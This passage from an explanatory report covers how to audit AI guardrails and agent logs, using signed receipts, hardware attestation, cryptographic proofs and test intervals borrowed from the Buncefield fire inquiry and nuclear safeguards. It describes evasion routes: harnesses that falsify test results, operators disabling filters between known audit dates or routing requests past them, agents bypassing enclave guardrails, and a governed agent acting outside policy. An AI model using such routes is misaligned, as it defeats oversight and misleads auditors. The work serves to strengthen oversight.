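The ledger has gaps at the start and end of a run. A harness doesn't send the last tool output back to the model, so the record of messages can't contain it. One of the two alterations missed in the runs with fixed rules changed "failed" to "passed" in such an output. For that output, the ledger held only the exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded, and the comparison didn't use it. The check for invented text also skips the prompts that the harness writes, so someone who knew the rules could put invented text in them.

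A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in the record. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a harness intercept failing tests and report them to the model as passed. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and each time the message log contained the false report exactly as the model received it. The exit codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. A message log shows what one program sent to another, but somebody has to observe the action itself to find out whether the message was true.

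*Hearsay* uses its ledger to check the harness and assumes that the operator is honest. That assumption is its most serious limit for an audit of a company, because whoever runs the test environment could rewrite the ledger. To check their own ledger, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the runs with fixed rules, and these matched byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. An AI company that runs its own model has no separate provider to supply such copies. Its ledger would catch a faulty harness, but an outside auditor would need a copy from somebody else, such as a cloud host, because the ledger would still be the company's own account.

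### Three verdicts on a claim about emails

Zhao and colleagues give auditors a rule based on the need for a second writer. They distinguish three verdicts on a claim that every action of a certain kind met a policy.

- The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that one authenticated action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete.
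- It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each of these actions met the policy.
- In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Their example is the invented firm mentioned earlier, which says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. They narrow this to a checkable claim that before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a person had approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

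| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| The server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the matching attachment at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
| The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
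| The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway recorded a fourth email that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email |

The chat confirmation and the server's permission may look alike to the person who clicks, but the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. The lost server log illustrates a rule from Nian and colleagues that if a field the policy depends on is missing from every place it could appear, no number of other log entries can settle the question.

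The fourth email shows that a second record isn't always enough. The gateway's record shows that somebody sent the email, but people also use the agent's account, so the claim may not cover it. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could have determined whether the claim applied. An operator that arranges for a second writer therefore needs to agree in advance on which details that writer records.

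### The proof and its assumptions

The earlier comparison of two quarters is an instance of a general result by Zhao and colleagues. They call a method of judging records sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. If two possible histories leave identical records but the claim is true in only one, a sound method can only return "undecidable". For the emails, a sound method can therefore never return "supported" from the agent's log alone, because the agent could always have left out an email that nobody approved.

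The proof relies on a simplified model in which the audited party can leave out actions but can't record actions that never happened. The impossibility result still holds without this restriction, since a party that can also invent entries is even harder to check. But the restriction affects what counts as an adequate second record. Suppose a cloud provider only counts requests, and its count of four matches the four entries in the filter's log. This shows that the log is complete only if the operator can't invent entries. Otherwise, the operator may have replaced a forbidden request with an invented harmless one. Aider's false paragraphs show how easy invention is, so the provider should record something that identifies each request, such as its hash.

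The model also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the email example, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. Those teams are independent enough if the firm's management is checking the team behind the agent, but not if the firm is making the claim to a customer, because all three records then come from the firm itself.

Finally, the proof uses certainty as its standard. Auditors usually accept a small risk of being wrong, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out sampling and which errors are large enough to matter. "Undecidable" therefore doesn't mean that an auditor can learn nothing from a self-written log. An auditor may have good reasons to think that an operator left nothing out, such as separate teams or staff who would object. But those reasons come from knowledge of the operator, and a longer or better-sealed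 log does not add to them.

### What a self-written log is still good for

The best argument for a self-written log is that it commits the operator to an account of events before anyone knows which parts will matter. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer in February, a user publishes it in May, and an outsider has kept daily checkpoints of the filter's log. If the log shows that the filter allowed the request with a score of 0.91, it contradicts the claim of correct enforcement. If it shows that the filter blocked the request, the record is false. If the request is missing, the log is incomplete. The operator can no longer choose the least damaging version, as it could with an ordinary database.

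This advantage depends on how soon the entries leave the operator's control. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the machine partway through logging. With one entry per second and an anchor after every 100 entries, this attacker could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of history before the takeover. A dishonest operator can do more, because it can control what enters the log from the first day, but it must still decide what to hide before it knows what outsiders will find.

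A self-written log can also contain evidence against its owner. In the email example, the agent's own entry shows that it sent the email that nobody had properly approved. Together with the server's log, this entry contradicts the claim that the control worked throughout March. Operators who log honestly will sometimes record their own failures, particularly when the logging software runs automatically and nobody reviews the entries first.

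Early commitment works less well against software faults, because a fault can omit entries without anyone having to guess which tool calls an auditor will later ask about. SWE-agent's run record left out every reply the program refused, and saving a checkpoint every second would not have changed that.

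## Signed receipts for each decision of an AI guardrail

A *guardrail* is a filter or rule that checks what enters or leaves an AI system. It can issue a signed record of each decision, called a *receipt*, that includes the policy version it applied, and give a copy to whoever sent the request. If the operator later drops the decision from its log, the sender still has a signed copy as evidence of it.

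RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), issues a signed receipt for each guardrail decision. The first version was supposed to produce cryptographic proofs, according to its paper, but the proof circuit in the released code was a dummy. The code also did not reproduce the performance the paper reported. Beshane removed the circuit and rebuilt the system as the smallest version whose claims could be tested from end to end.

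### One request, from policy text to audit

The program hashes the policy text before any request arrives and makes its decisions from that same text, so a caller can't attach the label of one policy to decisions made under another. If the policy text includes the threshold and an engineer forgot to lower it from a test value of 0.95, every receipt would carry a different hash from the approved policy's.

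Suppose a client then sends a request that the policy forbids.

1. The program hashes the request. The log will hold this hash and some metadata, but not the prompt.
2. It applies the policy and decides to block.
3. It gives the decision the next number in a single sequence, say 41,207. A lock admits one decision at a time, so a later number can't reach the log before an earlier one.
4. It writes the record to one of several files. With eight files, numbered 0 to 7, this record goes to file 7, the remainder when 41,207 is divided by eight.
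5. Depending on the setting, it waits until the computer reports that the record is on disk.
6. It signs the receipt and returns it. The receipt ties together the request's identifier and hash, the record, the sequence number and a flag for whether step 5 took place.

If a write to the log fails, the program stops, because carrying on would leave a gap in the sequence. A client that loses its connection can resend the request under the same identifier to get the original decision and receipt. The program rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content. After a restart, it removes an incomplete last record but refuses to open a log with a damaged complete record or a missing sequence number.

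A separate program later collects a run of records in a Merkle tree and signs a statement with the root, the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers, the policy's hash and the hash of the previous statement. If the client's receipt has sequence number 41,207 and the run goes from 40,000 to 49,999, the record must be at position 1,207, counting from zero. An auditor with the receipt checks the signatures on it and the statement, confirms that both refer to the same policy, and verifies an inclusion proof of 14 hashes. The auditor must get the operator's public key from an independent source, since a forger could supply a false log and a matching key.

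Keeping only a hash of the prompt protects privacy, but an auditor will need the original to rerun the policy. The protection is also weak for a field with few possible values, because anyone can hash each value and compare the results.

### Why the answer has to wait for the disk

A program that guarantees its evidence will survive a crash must wait until the record is on disk before it answers. If it answers first, a power failure before the write finishes leaves the client with a decision that the operator has no record of. Handing the write to a background task only changes the length of time between the answer and the write.

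RuntimeGuard-AI V2 lets the operator choose among three modes for writing records. In buffered mode, it passes each record to the operating system, which may keep it in memory for a while, and marks the receipt as not durable. In the other two modes, it forces each record to disk first, then marks the receipt as durable. In an audit, an operator could blame a crash for a missing record. A durable receipt rules out that explanation, provided that the disk had actually stored the data when it reported doing so.

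Beshane measured the overhead on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. These are the results for four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

| Mode | Median latency | Slowest 1% take at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no record | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Receipt, record buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Receipt, data forced to disk | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
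| Receipt, data and file details forced to disk | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Forcing each record to disk cut the rate from about 27,200 requests a second to about 242. Each forced write takes about 4 milliseconds and the lock admits one at a time, so with four workers most of the median 16 milliseconds is spent waiting. The median was 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while the rate stayed near 243 requests a second. Writing several records to disk at once, and holding their answers until the write finishes, would probably let them share the time of a single write, but Beshane did not measure this.

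For a chatbot that takes seconds to answer, 16 milliseconds hardly matters. The rate of 242 requests a second might matter, although it is about 21 million a day. Later steps are fast. Signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took 4 millionths of a second.

One prototype on one machine can show that the design works and that durable storage accounts for most of its overhead, but not how much overhead an AI company would see. The policy was a single set of text patterns, far simpler than a model that scores requests. The test involved no network. Each worker sent its next request only after the last one had finished, so the results don't show what happens when requests arrive faster than the program can handle them. Other disks could also give quite different figures.

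### What a receipt leaves open

The table lists five gaps that Beshane explicitly acknowledges, with an example of each for the filter and the kind of evidence that could expose it.

| Gap | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed calls | A bulk interface sends requests straight to the model | A second writer that records every request reaching the model |
| Replaced code | Someone with full control of the machine swaps the program, keys and logs together | Hardware attestation, with the approved hash kept elsewhere |
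| Suppressed records | The operator removes a decision before a signed root covers it | A client that kept its receipt |
| Forked histories | The operator signs one log for the auditor and another for its clients | Outside witnesses, or clients that compare roots |
| Policy code that never ran | A program signs "allowed" without applying the policy | Hardware attestation or a proof of correct computation |

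The last gap remains even though the receipt contains the policy's hash. The signature shows only that someone with the key signed a statement containing that hash. The statement could still be false, like the agent records that passed every hash check.

Receipts help against the suppression of log records, since a client can challenge the operator to produce the record that matches a receipt. This works only for clients who keep their receipts and have a reason to complain, such as a company that buys the service for its staff.

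### One administrator for the log and its check

BioFirewall, a safety filter for genome design, examines a plan for editing a human genome and allows it, flags it for review or refuses it. It also issues a signed "design passport", much like a receipt, and keeps a log chain. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) acknowledges that one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. Without an outside checkpoint, that person could shorten or rewrite the log unnoticed. The verifier can check the log against such a checkpoint, and the software can connect to an outside store, but the developers don't operate one.

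The passports have a similar weakness. By default, the software signs them with a shared secret key that it creates during installation and keeps in the same process as the filter. Anyone who can check a signature with such a key can also make one. Ali and colleagues conclude that a passport shows only that nobody without access to that process has altered it. Each passport contains a marker for the default key, so a recipient can refuse the passport, but the organization that installs BioFirewall has to set this up. A proper deployment would keep the key outside the filter and have a party that can't sign check the signatures.

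*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a proposal for a governance layer for AI agents, lists a compromised operator who alters old records among the threats its keyed log chain detects. However, it also assumes that the operator is trusted and holds the key. The chain can catch someone who tampers without the key, but an operator who has it can rewrite the log and compute valid new codes.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) divides the signing keys among several parties. Before an agent can release new software, for instance, it must collect signed statements from separate services for testing, code review and security scanning. Each statement carries an expiry time and a random identifier for that release, so the agent can't reuse an old one. A central program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule, such as at least two approvals and no critical vulnerabilities. If a statement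 is missing, it refuses the release. The action can't go ahead without these records, which creates a pressure to keep them that an ordinary safety log lacks. But a signature shows only who made a statement. If the testing service is wrong or somebody steals its key, the central program will approve the release on false evidence.

BioFirewall also shows why an auditor needs to know which code ran. Ali and colleagues report that a classifier caught 72% of a set of harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the benign sequences. They disclose that they evaluated this classifier separately and that the released filter uses a simpler method instead. An auditor who had only the test result and a signed log could easily assume that both came from the same program.

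### Hardware attestation

A *hardware attestation* is a signed statement from a chip, or from the cloud platform that controls it, about the software running on the chip. It relies on an *enclave*, an isolated part of a machine that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts in the enclave, the platform computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*. The program can later request a report that contains the measurement and data the program supplies, signed with a key that only the platform holds. An outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved program.

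Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to guardrails. Their measured program contains a public guardrail and controls everything that goes in and out of the developer's private agent, which it loads afterwards. For each answer, the program requests a report with a hash of the user's message x and the response r:

d = H(x, r)

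A user can compute the measurement from the published code and d from the conversation, without the developer revealing the agent. If both values match the report and the signature is valid, the response came through that program.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected every change. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't include an agent that tries to break out of the program around it. The researchers warn that a private agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest limiting the private part to text prompts.

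Running the guardrail and the agent in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than running them outside it. Each report added about 98 milliseconds, and a user could check it in about 5 milliseconds. The machine cost about 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104), mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

Two details of the experiment limit what its reports prove. The content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. In the version the researchers connected to a chat service, the signed hash also left out the user's message. Someone could show the answer next to a different question, and the report would still be valid.

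In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. The other 46% could have gone out with valid reports. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise such a report as proof of safety.

For the claim about January to March, an attestation report would be good evidence that the approved filter handled a particular request. It provides no evidence about requests that have no report. Those may have gone to an unguarded copy of the model, so the auditor still needs a second writer.

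### Attesting an evaluation

The same method can show that the model people use is the one that went through a safety test. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an auditor loads test code and questions into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. Neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a report that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The report goes into a public log. When a user later connects, another enclave checks that its model has the same hash.

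Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The enclave used ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but their prices give a ratio of about 48, and 21.7 is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.

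Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a graphics processor, so newer hardware should reduce it. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall by a factor of about five. *EnclaveX* (2026) ran a model of the same size on a recent Nvidia chip in its protected mode and found that attestation didn't slow the model down further. The protected mode adds its own overhead, which shrinks as the chip processes more text at once.

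A subtler problem is that no hash can establish whether a safety result for a compressed model also holds for the full one. The protocol lets a developer prove that one model is a compressed form of the other and offer the audit of the smaller one as an approximation. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though the two also ran with different settings.

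All of this depends on trusting the hardware's maker, in these experiments Amazon. Physical attacks on chips and their memory have weakened such guarantees. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes strong protection against tampering as essential.

### Proofs of correct computation

A cryptographic proof could show that a program computed a result correctly without anyone having to trust the hardware. The operator translates the computation into equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The auditor can check the proof much faster than the operator can make it. With a *zero-knowledge* proof, the auditor learns nothing else about those values, so the model and the prompt can stay secret.

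Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes such proofs for the actions of AI agents. The policy is written as a logical formula and then translated into polynomial equations. Suppose the filter must block every score of 80 or more out of 100, and a request scores 91. Proving that 91 is at least 80 takes six small equations. The operator writes the difference, 11, in five binary digits as 01011. Five of the equations require each digit b to satisfy b(1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. The sixth requires the number they form to equal the difference, so here 8 + 2 + 1 = 91 − 80. A score of 79 would fail because the difference would be −1. These systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which turns −1 into a number far too large for five binary digits.

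The score takes the most computation to prove. If it comes from a language model, the proof has to cover billions of multiplications for each token, as well as operations that are hard to express as polynomials, such as softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to one, and the model applies it to grids that compare every token with every other. With 512 tokens and 32 grids per layer, each layer has about 8.4 million entries. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proofs of training for models of one to two billion parameters and found that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies this part of the model as the bottleneck.

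*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys published systems and reports proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers also reported the time without a proof, proving took about ten to a thousand times as long. Proving can be slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that it took 104 seconds for 16 tokens with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on ordinary processors.

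Proving times are falling quickly, however. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Part of this gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the model, though an operator would probably want to hide a filter that attackers could study. If proving time shrank in proportion to model size, proving the score of a filter with 8 billion parameters on a 500-token prompt would take about two to three seconds. Proving a million such scores a day would keep 22 to 35 graphics processors fully occupied.

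That would be expensive, but perhaps feasible for a filter much smaller than the model it protects. Sources are more pessimistic about the largest models. An essay from the think tank IFP, which argues for building verification into AI chips, calls these proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the overhead for the largest models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable, and none of the four vendors it examined offered the proofs as a product.

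Another method needs less computation but gives somewhat less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator commits to all intermediate values of a computation in a Merkle tree and reveals only those along a chosen path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. The guarantee rests partly on an assumption about how intermediate values differ between models, which the paper supports with experiments, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions.

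### The latency claim for Aegis

Against this background, the times reported for Aegis look surprisingly short. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes how Aegis attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every action of an AI agent and shuts the agent down if a check fails. The abstract gives medians of 238 milliseconds for verification and about 9.4 milliseconds for publication overhead.

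The 238 milliseconds is the time the system took to detect one kind of tampering, not the delay for an ordinary request. Mazzocchetti changed the hash of the active policy while the system was running and timed the verification over 100 trials.

The 9.4 milliseconds for an ordinary action supposedly covers both making and checking a proof. That is hard to reconcile with a check that takes 238 milliseconds by itself, unless the proofs for ordinary actions are much simpler. They may cover only a small rule, like the comparison of 91 with 80, and not the model's computation. The baseline was also a different kind of agent, so the difference in time may not come from the proofs alone.

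Another result conflicts with the paper's central claim about Aegis, that an agent under it can't act outside its policy. The governed agent stayed within the policy in 98.2% of test episodes and published something the policy didn't allow in about 1.8%. The ungoverned agent stayed within the policy in 65.7%.

Outsiders can't easily resolve these questions. The tests were internal, the full source code is not available, and Mazzocchetti founded the company behind Aegis and owns the rights to it. The paper calls for independent replication. The mismatch between the first paper and its code came to light when Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI, because there was a released prototype to run.

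## How often to test: industrial shutdown systems and nuclear safeguards

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on records can test a filter directly by sending it a forbidden request. The result applies only to that moment, so the auditor has to decide when to test again. Three months is a popular interval, and one certificate for AI agents requires it, but fitting the financial calendar is not enough to justify it. Industrial plant operators and nuclear inspectors have both had to base their intervals on stronger grounds.

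### What a test interval buys

Some industrial controls do nothing for years. A switch near the top of a fuel tank, for example, closes the inlet valves only when the tank is about to overflow. If it breaks, nobody notices, because a broken switch looks the same as an idle one. Two international standards cover such controls: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, such as oil and chemicals. Under both standards, operators check for hidden failures by deliberately triggering the controls at intervals, which is called a *proof test*.

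Let λ be the rate of silent failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. The control then fails about λT times per interval, on average. A failure can start at any point in the interval with equal likelihood, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test finds it. The expected time out of action is λT × T/2 per interval, and dividing by T gives the average share of time:

share out of action ≈ λT/2

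Suppose the control fails once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. A quarter has 2,190 hours, so with quarterly tests the share is 0.00001 × 2,190 / 2, or about 1.1%. With yearly tests, it is about 4.4%. The formula is an approximation for small λT, and the exact figure for yearly tests is about 4.3%.

IEC 61508 grades controls that rarely have to act by this average. The lowest grade covers 1% to 10%, and the next covers 0.1% to 1%. With quarterly tests, the example falls just inside the lowest grade. Testing every 83 days would be enough for the next grade by this calculation, though the standard also sets other requirements.

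Real tests rarely exercise the whole control, so they miss some of the failures that the calculation so far assumed they would find. Suppose a test finds 90% of failures and the other 10% last until the operator replaces the control after ten years. The missed failures add 0.1 × 0.00001 × 87,600 / 2, or about 4.4 percentage points, to the average probability that the control is not working, however often the operator tests.

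| Time between tests | Share out of action if the test finds every failure | Share if it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| One month | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Three months | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| One year | 4.4% | 8.3% |

A yearly test that finds every fault does as well as a daily test that finds 90% of them. The best remedy is to add a less frequent but more thorough test. If the operator keeps the quarterly test and adds a yearly one that finds every fault, the share falls from 5.4% to 1.4%.

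For the filter, the missed 10% might be a bulk interface that leads straight to the model. An auditor who sends every test request through the public interface will never find it. Monthly visits would cost three times as much as quarterly ones and still leave the bulk interface untested.

The formula assumes that a failed control stays failed until somebody repairs it. A pass on 31 March therefore shows that the control worked on every day since the last test, if the test can detect every kind of failure. It does not show whether the control will work on 1 April. If the control fails the test, the fault may have started at any time since the last pass, and the operator has an average of 46 days of unprotected operation to investigate.

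### The switch at Buncefield

In December 2005, a regularly tested control failed to prevent one of the largest fires in peacetime Britain. *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account by the Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales.

On the evening of 10 December, gasoline began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and could set off three alarms as the level rose. An independent switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm if the gasoline rose above the three alarm levels to a higher limit. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the tank kept filling, and the switch didn't work either. By 05:37 gasoline was spilling from vents in the roof and forming a cloud of vapor,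 which grew to about 360 meters across and exploded shortly after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch worked by means of a weight that hung inside the tank. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved up and triggered the shutdown. A lever on the outside let a tester raise the same magnet by hand. The lever had three positions:

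- Horizontal was the normal position, in which the switch responded to the lid.
- Raising the lever tested the alarm circuit.
- Lowering it was a test for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912, which needed only the high-level function, this disabled the switch.

The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever horizontal. TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, did not explain this to its customers. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch in July 2004 without the padlock, apparently because its staff thought the lock only prevented tampering. After the periodic tests, the testers left the lever in the lower position or free to drop into it.

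A tester could thus raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass, let go and leave the switch disabled. The next test would probably succeed too, because raising the lever also lifted the magnet from where it had settled. The depot's schedule called for monthly tests. At one failure per 100,000 hours, the formula predicts that a switch tested monthly will be out of action 0.4% of the time. If the lever dropped after each test, the true share was close to 100%, and daily tests would not have reduced it. The formula assumes that testing a working control leaves it working, but here the test itself may have caused the failure.

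A filter can fail in the same way if an engineer switches it to a monitoring mode for a test and forgets to switch it back. Every test could then succeed even though the filter blocked nothing between tests. To rule this out, somebody has to check the settings after the test, preferably with an ordinary request that doesn't depend on any test mode. TAV's solution was a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

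The lever test also could not reveal a sunken lid that would never reach the weight, because the lever raised the magnet directly. Nobody tested the red emergency stop button on the control room screens either. It should have closed the valves on all the tanks, but it had never been connected, and several supervisors didn't know this.

Better records could have exposed the danger earlier. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they recorded only some of these faults. The depot's electronic defect log did not contain the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. According to the chemical engineers' institution IChemE, maintenance tests also found that the switches worked, while operating staff reported that they did not.

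Outside auditors had examined the depot's management systems. The Competent Authority criticizes the audits for checking whether a system existed but not whether anyone used it or it was effective. In auditing terms, they had assessed design but not operating effectiveness. According to the regulator HSE, the courts later convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

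Later versions of the gauge system had another safeguard, which didn't depend on test dates. They could compare the measured level with data on the fuel entering the tank and sound an alarm if the two didn't match. This might have caught the stuck gauge that night, well before the tank was full. It is similar to checking an agent's own record against a second one, except that it runs continuously instead of weeks later.

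### How nuclear inspectors choose an interval

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Diversion is deliberate, so a failure rate is of little use for this. The agency instead estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the *conversion time*.

The estimates assume that all the necessary plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, perhaps with dummy parts, and that the rest of the bomb is ready. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary specifies that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and sets three goals.

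| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same elements in pure compounds or unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The three-month and one-year goals are at the upper end of the estimated conversion times. For metal, the one-month goal is three to four times the conversion time, so a fully prepared state could finish the parts before a monthly inspection found anything missing. The goals therefore follow conversion times less closely than the principle suggests, probably because weekly inspections would be a heavy burden for both sides.

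These goals concern the sudden removal of enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A state could also take small amounts over many months. Inspectors look for this by comparing the full inventory with the accounts, usually over a longer period. As with the industrial control, frequent limited checks and rarer thorough ones detect different problems.

The goals can vary by state. The 2001 glossary allowed longer intervals where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA (2022) no longer lists the three figures among its safeguards concepts. The agency now plans inspections state by state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of material within a given period.

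An operator could choose the interval for an AI control in the same way, by asking how long a failure could last before it caused serious harm. For a filter, that may be seconds. If a single forbidden answer is dangerous, the harm is done once the user has read it, and testing at any practical interval can only limit how many such answers get out. A longer interval is easier to defend if misuse requires weeks of repeated requests, since a test might catch the fault before the user has finished.

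### Seals and cameras between inspections

An inspector who measures a container of plutonium in January and in April knows what was in it on those two days. To cover the time in between, the agency seals the container and may point a camera at it. The purpose is *continuity of knowledge*, which means the January measurement can still be trusted in April.

A seal makes it visible when someone opens a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Passive seals are single-use devices, such as a metal wire with a uniquely marked body. Active seals use a battery-powered circuit to constantly monitor a loop, often of optical fiber, and log every opening and closing. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the container and how the seal is attached, as well as the seal itself, because someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

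Nuclear safeguards are designed to allow for failures of seals and cameras. Some equipment regularly transmits data on its condition so that the agency can notice a fault or tampering in time to act. Where material is difficult to measure again, inspectors normally use two independent measures. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal doesn't prove theft, and inspectors have to measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

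A log chain shows whether entries have been altered, much as a seal shows whether a container has been opened, but someone still has to check that the original entries were accurate. Nuclear inspectors sometimes seal a container before measuring it, to keep the contents unchanged until they can return. Until they measure it, the intact seal is no evidence that the container holds plutonium. Similarly, an intact log chain doesn't show that a block recorded in the log actually happened.

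Nuclear safeguards differ from AI logs mainly in who controls the equipment. The safeguards agency uses its own seals and cameras, or shares them with a state or plant operator under special arrangements meant to protect the agency's independence. The operator of an AI model usually writes and stores the log itself.

### Adversaries who know the date

A state that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. According to the IAEA, a plant that has diverted material might conceal this by borrowing some from another plant for the duration of the inspection. Another method is to leave dummy fuel assemblies in place of the real ones.

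The agency can inspect both plants at about the same time, so the same material can't be counted twice. It can also choose dates at random and give little or no notice. For plants that make nuclear fuel, it combines short-notice random inspections with *mailbox declarations*, in which the plant submits its operating data almost as soon as the events happen. The plant must commit to an account before it knows whether inspectors will check it. Frequent checkpoints of a filter's log put the operator in the same position if an outsider holds the checkpoints.

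Borrowing has a counterpart in software. An operator that wanted to save money or avoid annoying customers could turn the filter off after the March audit and on again before the one in June. If the audit dates were published, this would take only two settings changes, whereas hiding missing plutonium by borrowing requires other plutonium to show the inspectors.

The agency calculates the chance of catching a temporary event from the number of checks and how long evidence of the event lasts. Suppose a filter is off for one week in a 90-day quarter and leaves no trace. One test on a random day has a 7 in 90 chance, or about 8%, of falling in that week. If the test would recognize the fault only nine times out of ten, the chance of catching it is 7%. The chance can be zero if the test is on a fixed date that the operator knows. This is a good reason to spread test requests over the quarter,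 but many tests can still miss a short failure. If the filter is off for a single hour, 13 tests at random times have only about a 0.6% chance of catching it.

### Where the formula fails for AI controls

The 1.1% result for quarterly tests depends on assumptions that fit a switch or valve reasonably well, but at least three of them don't hold for a filter.

Valves stick or corrode at a steady rate that engineers can estimate from many similar valves. Software does not wear out, and it mostly fails because somebody changed it or because it ran in conditions its developers had not foreseen. IEC 61508 calls such failures systematic and applies its failure rates only to random hardware faults. A second copy of the same program offers little protection, because it contains the same mistake.

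Suppose an operator updates its filter every week, and 2% of updates break it until somebody notices. After 13 updates, the chance that at least one has broken it is 23%. If the operator tests only at the end of the quarter, the filter is broken about 13% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% for the industrial control. Testing right after each update would find most of these failures immediately. Software should therefore be tested mainly when it changes rather than on a fixed schedule, although periodic tests are still useful for problems with other causes, such as a change in the surrounding network.

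Buncefield also shows the danger of an untested change. The depot's safety report required a formal review before staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch in 2004. The switch looked like a like-for-like replacement but needed a different test from the old one.

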